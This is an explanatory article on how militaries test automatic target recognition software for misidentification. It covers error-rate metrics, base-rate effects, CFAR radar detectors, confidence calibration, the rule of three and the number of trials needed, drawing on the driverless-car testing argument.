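# Testing how often weapons misidentify targets in realistic combat conditions

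## What a target identification test has to show

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target or non-target classes. The sensor may be a thermal camera, a video camera, a laser scanner or a radar that images the ground. Engineers have worked on such software since the 1960s, according to Schachter's textbook *Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), and much of that work has aimed at finding military vehicles on the ground from the air. ATR can steer a missile in the last seconds of its flight or mark possible targets on a screen for a person to look at.

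The software can misidentify an object, by treating a civilian, friendly or other non-target object as a target, or miss a real target by failing to recognise it. Before using a weapon with ATR, an army wants to know how often it will misidentify objects in combat. Nobody can count that in advance, so testers present the system with objects whose identity they have established independently (the ground truth) and count the wrong answers. The resulting error rate describes the objects, places and weather in the test, and it is hard to know how far it applies to others.

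### From sensor to engagement

A drone with a thermal camera might fly over a truck parked beside a line of trees. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the steps for processing such an image from army sensors. The software first removes noise, corrects dead pixels and steadies the image. Then it searches for candidate targets, which are regions that stand out from their surroundings. Some of the simplest detectors that Schachter describes slide a small window across the image and compare the average brightness inside it with the average just outside. The truck's warm engine produces a large difference, but a sunlit rock or a tractor may produce one too.

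The software then classifies each candidate. It measures features such as edges and the pattern of brightness, and compares them with stored templates or models or runs them through a neural network trained on labelled examples. The result is a class with a score, such as "military truck, 0.8". If the score passes a threshold, the system nominates the truck, meaning that it puts the truck forward as a target. The nomination is usually a short report that gives a position in the image, a position on the map, a class and a probability. The last step is engagement, which either a person or the weapon itself carries out.

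A truck that the search overlooks never reaches the classifier. Developers often measure a classifier alone, on small pictures already cropped around known vehicles, so the resulting figure leaves out every search error. Radar engineers traditionally split the chain into pre-screening (throwing out empty background), discrimination (separating likely targets from natural clutter) and classification. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the radar work, reports that "detection" often meant pre-screening alone in early papers and has since come to cover discrimination as well. Two detection rates from different decades may therefore cover different stages.

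### Why a tank is easier than a truck

The US Army's night vision laboratory has long used a four-level scale for how precisely an observer can make out a target. It goes back to experiments in the late 1950s in which volunteers looked at scale models through image intensifiers. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations*, revised it to include people and civilian vehicles. In the revised scale, detection means only that an observer has seen something worth a closer look and changes magnification or switches sensor. It doesn't imply that the object is military. Classification separates tracked from wheeled vehicles, or humans from other animals. Recognition picks out a category within the class, such as a tank rather than a personnel carrier. Identification gives the model, such as a T-80 rather than an M1A2.

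Other engineers use the same words differently. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, follows the usage typical of the ATR literature, in which classification means telling a tank from a truck, recognition means telling one model from another, and identification means picking out a single vehicle, down to its serial number. An "identification rate" of 90 percent could therefore refer to telling models apart or to the far harder task of picking out a single vehicle.

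For a tank, the level of recognition nearly settles whether the object is military. The only civilian tracked vehicles that Self and colleagues list at this level are bulldozers and excavators, and a tank looks like neither. The tank may still be friendly or captured. Trucks are harder to classify because armies and businesses both use heavy transports, light transports and pick-ups, sometimes the same models, and fighters mount guns on commercial pick-ups. Some vehicle types share a chassis or a top structure, and Schachter points out that they cannot be told apart when only the shared part is visible. A sharper picture does not necessarily help. At the finest level that Self and colleagues define, an observer can name the make and model of a civilian car, but they add that the object's allegiance is still unconfirmed. The older definitions, from about 1992, counted allegiance as part of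 identification.

A truck is often military because of who is using it and for what, and a thermal camera does not record that. Dudgeon makes the general point that when two targets look identical in a given sensor's data, money spent on a better algorithm for telling them apart from that data alone is wasted. Telling them apart requires a different sensor or information from elsewhere, such as earlier surveillance of the same site.

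People are harder still to identify. Under the 2005 definitions, an observer has to tell a rifle from a rake or a shovel, and a handgun from a mobile phone. Self and colleagues say that whether someone is a combatant does not fit on the scale, because the observer has to weigh clothing, posture and carried objects together with knowledge of the situation. A test of how well a system finds rifles is useful, but it does not measure how well the system finds combatants.

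### Counting the errors

Engineers usually present the results of a recognition test in a confusion matrix, a table with each object's true identity along one side and the system's answer along the other. The counts below come from an imaginary test with 400 vehicles, in which tanks and military trucks are the targets.

| True identity | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "military truck" | Labelled "not a target" | Total |
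|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 92 | 3 | 5 | 100 |
| Military truck | 2 | 78 | 20 | 100 |
| Civilian truck | 1 | 29 | 170 | 200 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the correct answers, 340 out of 400, for an overall accuracy of 85 percent. That figure counts all errors equally, although their consequences are very different. The three tanks labelled as military trucks are mistakes about type, and the system would still have nominated a real target. The 25 targets in the "not a target" column are misses. The misidentifications are in the bottom row, where the system labelled 30 of 200 civilian trucks as targets. This gives a false-positive rate (the share of non-target objects that the system labels as targets) of 15 percent. The share of nominations that are wrong can differ from 15 percent because it also depends on how many civilian and military vehicles are in the scene.

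If the testers had left out civilian trucks, the matrix would have no bottom row and they could not have calculated a false-positive rate. The same test with only tanks and bulldozers might still have produced an excellent matrix. Dudgeon recommends recording each entry as a ratio of counts instead of a percentage, so that readers can see how much data it is based on. Thirty out of 200 and three out of 20 are both 15 percent, but the first is a much more reliable estimate.

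Some errors do not fit in such a table. If the software flags a shadow or a patch of warm ground as a target, the ground truth contains no vehicle to match it to, and there is no obvious way to count the chances the software had to make that mistake. Engineers therefore often report false alarms per square kilometre or per hour. These figures are not directly comparable with a false-positive rate per vehicle.

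### Three uses of the same software

What a misidentification leads to depends on what happens after nomination.

Pentagon policy calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets itself. Once an operator sends it into an area, it searches for objects, classifies them and attacks those it nominates as targets, without anyone looking at the particular object first. It could misidentify any civilian truck in the area, so a test has to cover whatever the weapon is likely to meet there, including things its designers did not have in mind.

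With a homing munition, by contrast, an operator has already chosen the target. For example, the operator marks a truck on a screen, and the software has to track that truck while the munition flies towards it. The test should look for switches, where the munition loses the chosen truck behind a building and homes in on another truck nearby. A test of homing alone cannot show whether the operator chose well, because a munition that homes flawlessly will still fly to a civilian truck if the operator marked one. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine.

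A decision aid nominates targets to a person, who decides what to do about them. Ratches calls this aided target recognition, and Schachter puts most existing ATR systems in this group. CNAS mentions Israel's reported use of AI for targeting in Gaza. The error rate that matters for a decision aid is that of the person and the software together, because the person may catch a wrong nomination or approve it, and may also trust the software enough to stop looking for what it has missed. Testing the software alone shows how many wrong nominations a person will have to deal with, which is useful to the buyer but is not the rate of wrongful attacks.

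The boundaries between these uses can shift once a system is in service. Schachter expects operators to defer to software once it recognises targets better than they do, making their approval a formality.

### The ladder of tests

Developers normally begin by feeding recorded images to the software one at a time. A scoring program compares the position of each nomination with the ground truth. In the army method that Ratches describes, a nomination within a set margin of a real target counts as a detection, and one anywhere else counts as a false alarm. The testers must keep the images used to train the software separate from those used to test it. They also need scoring rules, which can change the result. Schachter notes that the ground-truth file may list targets that the software can miss without penalty, such as those out of range or too faint for the eye to see. Published papers usually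 contain developers' tests of their own work, whereas a decision to deploy normally rests on independent tests, including blind ones in which the developer does not know the answers.

Stored images cost little to reuse, so tests that use them can include many trials. Schachter's comparison of detection algorithms used about 30,000 image regions in each of two infrared bands. Later stages of testing cost more per trial. The Small Diameter Bomb II, an American glide bomb with a seeker for moving and stationary targets, is an example of how the number of trials changes from one stage to the next.

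The second rung is captive carry, in which an aircraft flies the seeker over targets without releasing a weapon. In an early series of these flights, the manufacturer, Raytheon, mounted the bomb's seeker on a helicopter and tracked moving vehicles from different distances, angles and altitudes, according to *Small Bomb's Seeker Demonstrated* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2016 the programme had made over 2,260 target runs across varied terrain and conditions, with more than 483 hours of seeker operation, according to the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose independent office oversees operational tests. Captive carry tests the seeker over real terrain and in real atmospheric conditions, but the seeker does not fly the weapon's own final approach, and a misidentification has no consequences.

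In range firing, unlike in captive runs, the aircraft releases the weapon. DOT&E recorded that by 2017 the Air Force had completed 26 flights of guided test vehicles and 13 live-fire tests of the bomb, all in contractor-led testing. That is 39 shots, compared with more than two thousand captive runs. Engineers use this kind of developmental testing to find faults and check the weapon against its specification, and they generally know what is on the range.

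In an operational test, typical users operate the weapon under realistic conditions to find out whether it works for its mission. The first phase for the Small Diameter Bomb II ended in December 2019, after F-15E aircraft had released 59 weapons. According to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, the missions included satellite navigation jamming, attacks with several weapons in one pass and an abort on command. DOT&E's report on that phase is classified.

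The Department of Defense has separate guidance for developmental and operational testing. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) cover the design stage, while *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of the same technologies.

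The tests most like combat tend to have the fewest trials. An evaluator who wants a large sample has to rely on stored images and captive flights, and then needs a reason to think the results will hold when a crew releases the weapon over unfamiliar ground.

### What makes an error rate credible

Ratches considers a measured curve of detections against false alarms unique to the software, scene, training images and test images that produced it. For example, one of the brightness detectors in Schachter's comparison was among the best on his infrared images, but Schachter warns that it would not have been if more of the targets had been colder than their background. He regards all such measures as "ballpark predictions" of performance in combat.

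In the earlier example of 30 civilian trucks out of 200, if the testers used 200 different trucks and chose them fairly, a standard 95 percent confidence interval around the 15 percent runs from about 11 to 21 percent. If they instead photographed ten trucks 20 times each from a circling aircraft, the table would look the same, but the interval should be much wider. Results for pictures of the same truck tend to match, so the test would contain far fewer than 200 independent trials. The source of the labels also matters. If an analyst labeled the trucks from the images, instead of someone standing beside each truck and recording whose it was, the test partly measures agreement with the analyst.

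For an error rate to be credible, testers must therefore report the objects in the test (non-targets as well as targets), the operating conditions, the number of independent trials, the source of the ground truth and the remaining uncertainty. Operating conditions are everything about the target, sensor and surroundings that can change the result, including viewing angle, weather, camouflage and clutter (the background and other objects that can hide a target or be mistaken for one). In the imaginary test, the testers might report that the software labelled 30 of 200 different civilian trucks as military, a false-positive rate of 15 percent with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 21 percent. They would add that a thermal camera viewed each truck once, from two kilometres away, on dry summer days in open farmland, and that ownership was checked on the ground.

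## Which error rate: base rates and crowded scenes

An operator cannot tell from the 15 percent false-positive rate in the imaginary test how likely a nomination on the screen is to be wrong. Engineers use several other rates, and a system that looks excellent on one can look useless on another.

### What each rate measures

The probability of detection, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real targets that the system nominates. In the imaginary test it was 175 out of 200, or 87.5 percent. A commander can use it to estimate how many enemy vehicles the system will miss, but it does not count civilians nominated by mistake, so software that nominated every vehicle in sight would score 100 percent.

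The important figure for a civilian driver is the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the system will flag a vehicle like theirs. Someone planning a search can use the number of false alarms per square kilometre to work out how many false nominations the search will produce.

Precision is the share of nominations that really are targets. In the imaginary test it was 175 out of 205, or 85 percent. An operator can use it to judge how far to trust a new nomination.

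All these figures depend on the threshold score at which the system nominates an object. With a lower threshold, it finds more targets but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the probability of false alarm at every threshold, showing how many more false alarms come with each gain in detection. Dudgeon warns that the curve can be hard to draw for real systems, because they may have several settings that act like thresholds and because backgrounds may be too varied for a single noise figure to describe.

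A classic ROC curve plots the share of targets detected against the share of non-targets mistaken for targets. Adding more civilian vehicles of the same kinds therefore does not change the curve, but precision, the share of declared targets that are real, may fall sharply.

### Fifty targets or five

Suppose a system detects 95 percent of targets and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for targets. The expected number of true detections is 0.95 times the number of targets, and the expected number of false detections is 0.01 times the number of civilian vehicles. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

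| | 50 targets, 50 civilian vehicles | 5 targets, 2,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| True nominations | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| False nominations | 0.5 | 20 |
| Precision | 99% | 19% |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 99% |

The first column could represent a test range and the second a town with a few military vehicles. The software has the same two error rates in both. Only the base rate (the share of objects that are real targets) differs, and because it drops from 50 percent on the range to about 0.25 percent in the town, four out of five nominations in the town are wrong. Half the nominations are wrong once there are 95 civilian vehicles for every target.

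Better detection would hardly help, because finding all five targets in the town would raise the system's precision only from 19 to 20 percent. To reach 95 percent precision while still finding 4.75 targets, the system could make only 0.25 false nominations on average. That is a false-positive rate of 0.0125 percent, or one in 8,000 civilian vehicles, and a test would need tens of thousands of these vehicles to demonstrate it. A stricter threshold might achieve that rate but would normally miss more targets. If detection fell to 40 percent at that rate, for instance, precision would be 89 percent, and the system would miss three of the five targets.

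An ROC curve makes the required improvement easy to overlook. On a plot ten centimetres wide, a false-positive rate of 1 percent lies one millimetre from the left edge. The rate needed in the town lies about a hundredth of a millimetre from that edge, so both points would appear to be on the axis.

Psychologists call ignoring how rare something is the base-rate fallacy. The same arithmetic can make most positive results false when doctors test for a rare disease. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that detects intruders in computer networks, where nearly all activity is innocent. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, Erbacher (2022) finds that people in that field still lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

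The example probably understates the system's false alarms. It assumes that the 1 percent rate stays the same in a crowded town, and it leaves out false alarms from anything other than vehicles. But it counts only nominations, and an operator might reject some of the 20 civilian vehicles.

### Holding the false-alarm rate constant

In theory, the best radar detector weighs how well a patch of the image fits a target against how well it fits the background, and requires stronger evidence where targets are rarer. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, 2018) points out that this requires knowing the base rate, meaning the proportions of target and background in the scene, which designers in practice do not know. They therefore usually choose an acceptable probability of false alarm and design the detector to find as many targets as that limit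 allows.

The usual tool for this is the constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, which adjusts its threshold to each part of the image. It compares the brightness of each cell in the image with that of a ring of surrounding cells. A guard area of unused cells separates the cell from the ring, so that a large vehicle does not spill into the ring and distort the comparison. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, describe a version built at Lincoln Laboratory with 80 cells in the ring. It subtracts the ring's mean brightness from the cell's brightness and divides the result by the ring's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the result exceeds a fixed constant, the detector marks the cell as a possible target.

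A simpler version uses only the mean of the ring. For uniform ground, where reflected power follows a standard statistical pattern, a cell must be at least N(P^(−1/N) − 1) times as bright as the mean to count as a detection, where N is the number of cells in the ring and P is the chosen probability of a false alarm in any one cell. With 56 cells and a probability of one in a thousand, the multiple is about 7.4. The threshold rises with the mean on brighter ground, so the false-alarm rate stays at one in a thousand per cell. An image of a million cells would still contain about a thousand false detections for later stages to remove.

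The calculation assumes that the ring contains no other target and that its clutter is the same kind as the clutter around the test cell. El-Darymli and colleagues say these assumptions fail in many real scenes. In a town, a single ring may cover a smooth car park, a metal roof and a row of parked vans. Suppose the test cell and half of the ring lie on rough ground, and the other half lies on a smooth surface that reflects a tenth as much power. The smooth half lowers the mean, which raises the false-alarm probability from the intended 0.1 percent to about 2.2 percent. If the test cell is on the smooth side instead, the threshold rises to about 40 times the average brightness of its own surface, and the detector may miss a real vehicle.

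Engineers have developed many variants to deal with this. One splits the ring into four sides and uses the brightest, which reduces false alarms where two surfaces meet, but a bright object nearby can hide a target. Another uses the darkest side, which works better near bright objects but performs poorly at edges. Zhou and colleagues explain that the size of the ring is also a compromise, because a large ring tends to straddle different surfaces and a small one contains too few cells for a steady estimate. They conclude that no single statistical model of clutter can follow the abrupt changes at the edge of a city.

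Even without edges, the clutter may not fit the formula. The Lincoln Laboratory detector keeps a constant false-alarm rate only if brightness follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and Novak and colleagues note that clutter in high-resolution images typically does not. Dudgeon adds that real distributions often have more extreme values than a Gaussian one, which leads engineers to underestimate false alarms. *A Periscope Detection Radar* (Ousborne, Griffith and Yuan, 1997) describes a naval radar whose detector would raise about one false alarm a day if clutter changed randomly from one scan to the next. At sea, breaking waves returned strong echoes for several seconds at a time, and there were many orders of magnitude more false detections than this model predicted. The designers needed a second stage of processing to tell waves from periscopes.

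Bright targets can cause false alarms. In simulations with 20 targets, *CT-CFAR* (2025) found that several established detectors raised more false alarms as the signal grew stronger, mainly because they registered the faint side echoes of real targets as additional targets. The paper's new detector kept its false-alarm rate nearly constant, but that result comes only from simulated echoes.

### False alarms at Lincoln Laboratory

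The Lincoln Laboratory detector was the first stage of a complete recognition system for tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers. Novak and colleagues tested the system on radar images of 5 square kilometres of clutter, 177 uncamouflaged targets and 162 targets under radar camouflage. The first stage produced about 30 false alarms per square kilometre. The second stage rejected natural clutter by its texture and reduced this to 3 per square kilometre. The third stage compared the remaining objects with stored images of the three vehicle types and reduced it to 0.3.

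Detection of camouflaged targets fell at the same time, from 82 percent after the first stage to 75 and then 70 percent. Detection of uncamouflaged targets stayed at 100 percent, but this was not an independent result, because the developers had trained the system on those same targets and set its thresholds to find all of them. On simpler radar data with a single polarisation, the system detected only 24 percent of the camouflaged targets at the same final false-alarm density, so a false-alarm figure means little without the matching detection figure.

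A rate of 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre over 5 square kilometres is one or two false alarms. The same errors appear in the confusion matrix as 14 percent, the share of clutter objects reaching the third stage that were classified as armoured personnel carriers. About 15 objects reached that stage, so 14 percent is about two. A reader could find 0.3 reassuring and 14 percent alarming without realising that both describe the same mistakes.

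The test had no realistic base rate, because the laboratory processed the targets and the clutter separately. Pooling the results would give about 290 detected targets and one or two false alarms, a precision above 99 percent, but for a landscape with 68 military vehicles in every square kilometre. In a search of 1,000 square kilometres for ten camouflaged vehicles, the same rates would produce seven true nominations and 300 false ones, a precision of about 2 percent. Radars and software have changed a great deal since 1993, but the same calculation applies to any system with a known false-alarm density.

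### What accuracy and average precision conceal

In the running example, overall accuracy rises from 97 percent on the range to 99 percent in the town, even though precision falls from 99 to 19 percent. Accuracy rises because the 1,980 civilian vehicles that the system correctly ignores far outnumber all its other results. Software that never nominated anything would score even higher, at 99.75 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, but the result then describes a scene in which half the vehicles are targets.

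The usual score for software that finds objects in a larger image is mean average precision (mAP). The software draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. A scoring program counts the box as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough, which is 50 percent in the common version called mAP50. The program then lowers the confidence threshold step by step and calculates precision and recall each time. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes average precision as the mean of these precision values, each weighted by the increase in recall from the previous step. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes.

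Each of those precision values depends on the mixture of objects in the test images. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed this by changing only the images. It took COCO, a standard test set of 5,000 everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, and added 3,772 photographs that contained none of those classes. The score of one leading detector, YOLOv9-E, dropped from 72.8 to 65.7 at the 50 percent overlap standard. The detector found as many objects as before, but it also reported objects that weren't there in the added photographs, often with high confidence.

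The size of the drop does not carry over directly to other scenes. Liu and colleagues chose pictures that had fooled another detector, such as dugongs it mistook for bears, so ordinary backgrounds might cause a smaller drop. However, the original photographs outnumbered the added ones, whereas a drone may fly for hours over ground without a single target.

Average precision also conceals how a detector performs at the threshold an army would actually use. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) notes that a civilian detector has to operate at one threshold, while mAP summarises all of them, and that mAP is hard to translate into a likelihood of missing an object or raising a false alarm. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows that a false detection ranked below the last correct one leaves average precision unchanged. Two systems can therefore have equal scores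 when one produces many more false boxes, and an operator who lowers the threshold to avoid missing anything will see those extra boxes.

Published radar results are open to the same objections. Zhou and colleagues list a detector that scored an mAP50 of 99.6 percent on a widely used set of ship images, which contains 2,456 ships in 1,160 pictures, or about two per picture. They consider such benchmarks close to saturation. They also criticise researchers for relying on mAP50 alone, because it does not adequately reflect missed and false detections.

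### When a confidence score means something

An operator who sees "military truck, 0.8" will probably think there is an 80 percent chance that the object is a military truck. That is correct only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the objects it scores at 0.8 are military trucks. Testers can check this by grouping nominations with similar scores and comparing the average score in each group with the share that were right. Average precision can't replace this check because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score, for example, would not change the average precision.

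A program's confidence score can be much higher than its accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes an experimental US Air Force program that recognised targets well in ideal conditions but did much worse after a small change. Its accuracy was about 25 percent while it reported 90 percent confidence. Military Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." The figures come from Simpson's remarks about one experiment, so they are better evidence that such a failure can happen than of how often it does.

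A score can also become miscalibrated without any change in how the software scores individual vehicles. Suppose that a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of targets and civilian vehicles. Objects with that score then include four targets for every civilian vehicle. In the town there are 400 civilian vehicles for every target, so the odds that an object with the same score is a target are four to 400, a probability of about 1 percent. A score of 0.99 would correspond to about 20 percent. Developers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but in combat they will often have to guess it.

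Calibration alone is not enough either. About 0.25 percent of the vehicles in the town are targets, so a system that gave every vehicle a score of 0.0025 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the targets.

### Errors per area, engagement, nomination or object

A rate per square kilometre includes false alarms from every source, but it depends on where the testers measure it. If the 2,000 civilian vehicles in the running example are spread over 10 square kilometres, the system produces two false nominations per square kilometre. Over 10 square kilometres of farmland with 20 vehicles, it produces 0.02 per square kilometre, so a supplier could make the same system look a hundred times better by testing it there.

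Rates per hour or per mission have the same weakness. Ousborne and colleagues describe an older periscope radar that worked in the open ocean, where there was little else to detect. Near the coast, small boats and debris filled the display and overwhelmed its operators. The designers of its automated successor aimed for one false alarm per airborne mission, and they counted anything other than a periscope, including a small boat, as a false alarm. The radar would meet this demanding standard far more easily on a mission over an empty sea than on one past a fishing port.

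The rate per engagement, meaning the share of attacks that strike something other than an intended target, is closest to the harm that people worry about. It depends on much more than recognition software. If an autonomous munition came across the town's vehicles in random order and attacked the first one it nominated, the chance that the vehicle was civilian would be about 81 percent. The same software might have a much lower rate per engagement if an operator rejected most of the false nominations before any attack. The rate also leaves out the number of attacks. A campaign with 2 errors in 10 attacks has a rate of 20 percent and one with 50 errors in 1,000 attacks has a rate of 5 percent, but the second campaign strikes 25 times as many wrong objects.

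Designers of checking procedures can use precision, the share of nominations that are correct, to estimate how much of the work will be rejecting mistakes. But a system can achieve high precision by nominating almost nothing, so a report of precision must also include the number of missed targets.

The false-positive rate per object is the most useful one for a new place, since anyone can combine it with the detection probability and an estimate of local traffic to calculate precision there. Testers still have to say what counts as one object, because a rate per frame of video differs from a rate per truck. A drone's camera may record the same truck in hundreds of frames. If each frame carried an independent 1 percent chance of a false nomination, ten frames would bring the chance of at least one to almost 10 percent. The software tends to repeat its answer for the same truck, so the true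 figure is probably lower.

An average over all civilian vehicles can also be misleading. The 20 false nominations in the town might all come from 100 flatbed lorries, which would make the false-positive rate 20 percent for lorries and zero for everything else. In a district where most of the traffic is flatbed lorries, the average of 1 percent would be far too low. Testers therefore need to report the counts for each type of vehicle, along with the detection rate at the same threshold, so that users can recalculate precision for the traffic in a given place.

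## How many trials are enough, and what driverless cars teach

To reach 95 percent precision in the example town, the system could mistake no more than one in 8,000 civilian vehicles for a target. Testers would need about 24,000 different civilian vehicles to demonstrate that rate, and the software could not mistake any of them for a target.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the software mislabels a share p of civilian vehicles, so that it gets any one vehicle right with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that a mistake on one vehicle makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely, it gets n vehicles right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Such a run is improbable when p is large, so a clean test is evidence that p is small. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5 percent. The highest error rate that a clean test leaves open then solves

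(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, called the rule of three, to surgeons for samples above 30. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 60 operations can rule out only a risk above 5 percent.

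By the exact formula, a test needs 299 civilian vehicles without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1 percent, and 23,965 to show that it is below 0.0125 percent. The 95 percent describes the reliability of the test procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without an error.

A single error raises the bound considerably. With one error in 100 vehicles, the observed rate is 1 percent, but the one-sided upper bound is 4.7 percent, because in 5 percent of such tests, software with a true rate of 4.7 percent would make at most one error. Testers who want to allow for one error need 473 vehicles instead of 299 to demonstrate 1 percent, and about 38,000 to demonstrate the rate for the town. They also have to choose the number of vehicles in advance, because the formula doesn't hold if they keep adding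 vehicles until the result looks good.

Even software with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent allowed, would fail the test about a quarter of the time by making at least one error in 299 vehicles.

The rule of three leaves out everything known before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include such knowledge, and that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in later calculations. But for a weapon, the earlier knowledge may come from the developer, or from an older version in easier surroundings, so a buyer would want to see the estimate calculated both with and without it.

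*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose testers try 300 vehicles of each of ten types and see no errors. The bound for each type is 1 percent, and averaging the ten bounds still gives 1 percent, but pooling the 3,000 trials gives 0.1 percent. The pooled figure is correct for that mix of vehicles, but it doesn't rule out an error rate of nearly 1 percent for one type.

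### A thousand pictures of ten trucks

All of this assumes independent trials, but results for images of the same vehicle tend to match. The correlation between two such results, ρ, is 0 if one doesn't help predict the other and 1 if they always agree. With m images of each vehicle, the variance of the measured error rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent images. For 100 images of each of ten vehicles and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, so the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

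| Vehicles | Images of each | Total images | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Beyond a certain point, more pictures of the same ten vehicles add no information about the error rate. If the software made no errors on the 1,000 images, a tester who counted each image as an independent trial would claim an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the error rate. With 20 independent trials, the bound is about 14 percent.

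The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers cannot check it with a test that produced no errors, because every result is the same. They can estimate it from earlier tests in which the software made errors. Without such tests, the cautious choice is to count each vehicle as one trial, which gives a bound of 26 percent for ten vehicles.

Errors in identifying different vehicles can also share a cause. A camera over one junction might record 24,000 cars in a few sunny days, but all from one angle and in much the same weather.

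### Spreading few trials over many conditions

An army can't afford 299 vehicles for every combination of weather, light and camouflage, but it can still learn a good deal by choosing the combinations well. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, found that testers of ATR software usually changed one condition at a time from a standard set-up. It recommended factorial designs, which change several at once.

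Suppose testers have 240 civilian trucks and want to know how rain, dusk and a tarpaulin over the load affect false positives. If they changed one condition at a time, they would use 60 trucks in the standard set-up, 60 in rain, 60 at dusk and 60 with tarpaulins. The comparison for rain would use only 120 of the trucks, and no truck with a tarpaulin would be tested in rain.

In a full factorial design they would view 30 trucks in each of the eight combinations. Each of the three comparisons (rain against dry weather, dusk against daylight, and covered against uncovered) would then use all 240 trucks, with half in each condition. The one-at-a-time plan would need roughly 480 trucks for the same precision. The factorial design also reveals joint effects, such as a tarpaulin that causes errors only when wet.

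A fractional design uses only some of the combinations. Four of the eight are enough to keep each condition balanced:

| Trucks | Rain | Dusk | Tarpaulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | No | No |
| 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 60 | No | Yes | Yes |

Rain occurs in every row that has dusk or a tarpaulin but not both, and in no other row, so with this smaller set of trials the testers cannot separate the effect of rain from a joint effect of dusk and tarpaulins. Testing only a fraction of the combinations becomes more attractive as the number of conditions grows. Seven conditions with two settings each have 128 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones can separate the effect of each condition from the joint effect of any pair, provided that effects involving three or more conditions are negligible.

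Higdon analysed the results with logistic regression, a model in which each condition multiplies the odds of an outcome. If the odds of an error are 1 to 99 in the standard set-up, and rain and dusk each triple them, the model predicts odds of 9 to 99 for a rainy dusk, an error rate of about 8 percent. He found that these methods made evaluations more accurate and efficient, but he used simulated results and chose the true effects himself. Real software may react to combined conditions in ways no simple model predicts.

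A well-designed experiment also cannot prove that errors are rare in one particular combination of conditions. If the software made no errors on the 30 covered trucks in the rain at dusk, the upper bound on the error rate for that combination alone would still be about 10 percent. Designed experiments are better at finding the conditions that cause errors, so that testers can run their remaining trials there.

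### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Developers of driverless cars have the same problem, but the errors they need to measure are rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-error formula, treating each mile driven as a trial and each death as an error. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

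That is the best case, in which nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were really 20 percent safer than human drivers, a trial would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving. For reported injuries, the distance is 3.9 million miles if none occur.

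The calculation treats every mile as an equivalent trial of the same car, but developers keep changing the software, and a million miles on dry suburban streets are weak evidence of how a car will drive in snow. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. They suggested adding simulation, scenario tests, accelerated tests, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

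### Evidence from something other than mileage

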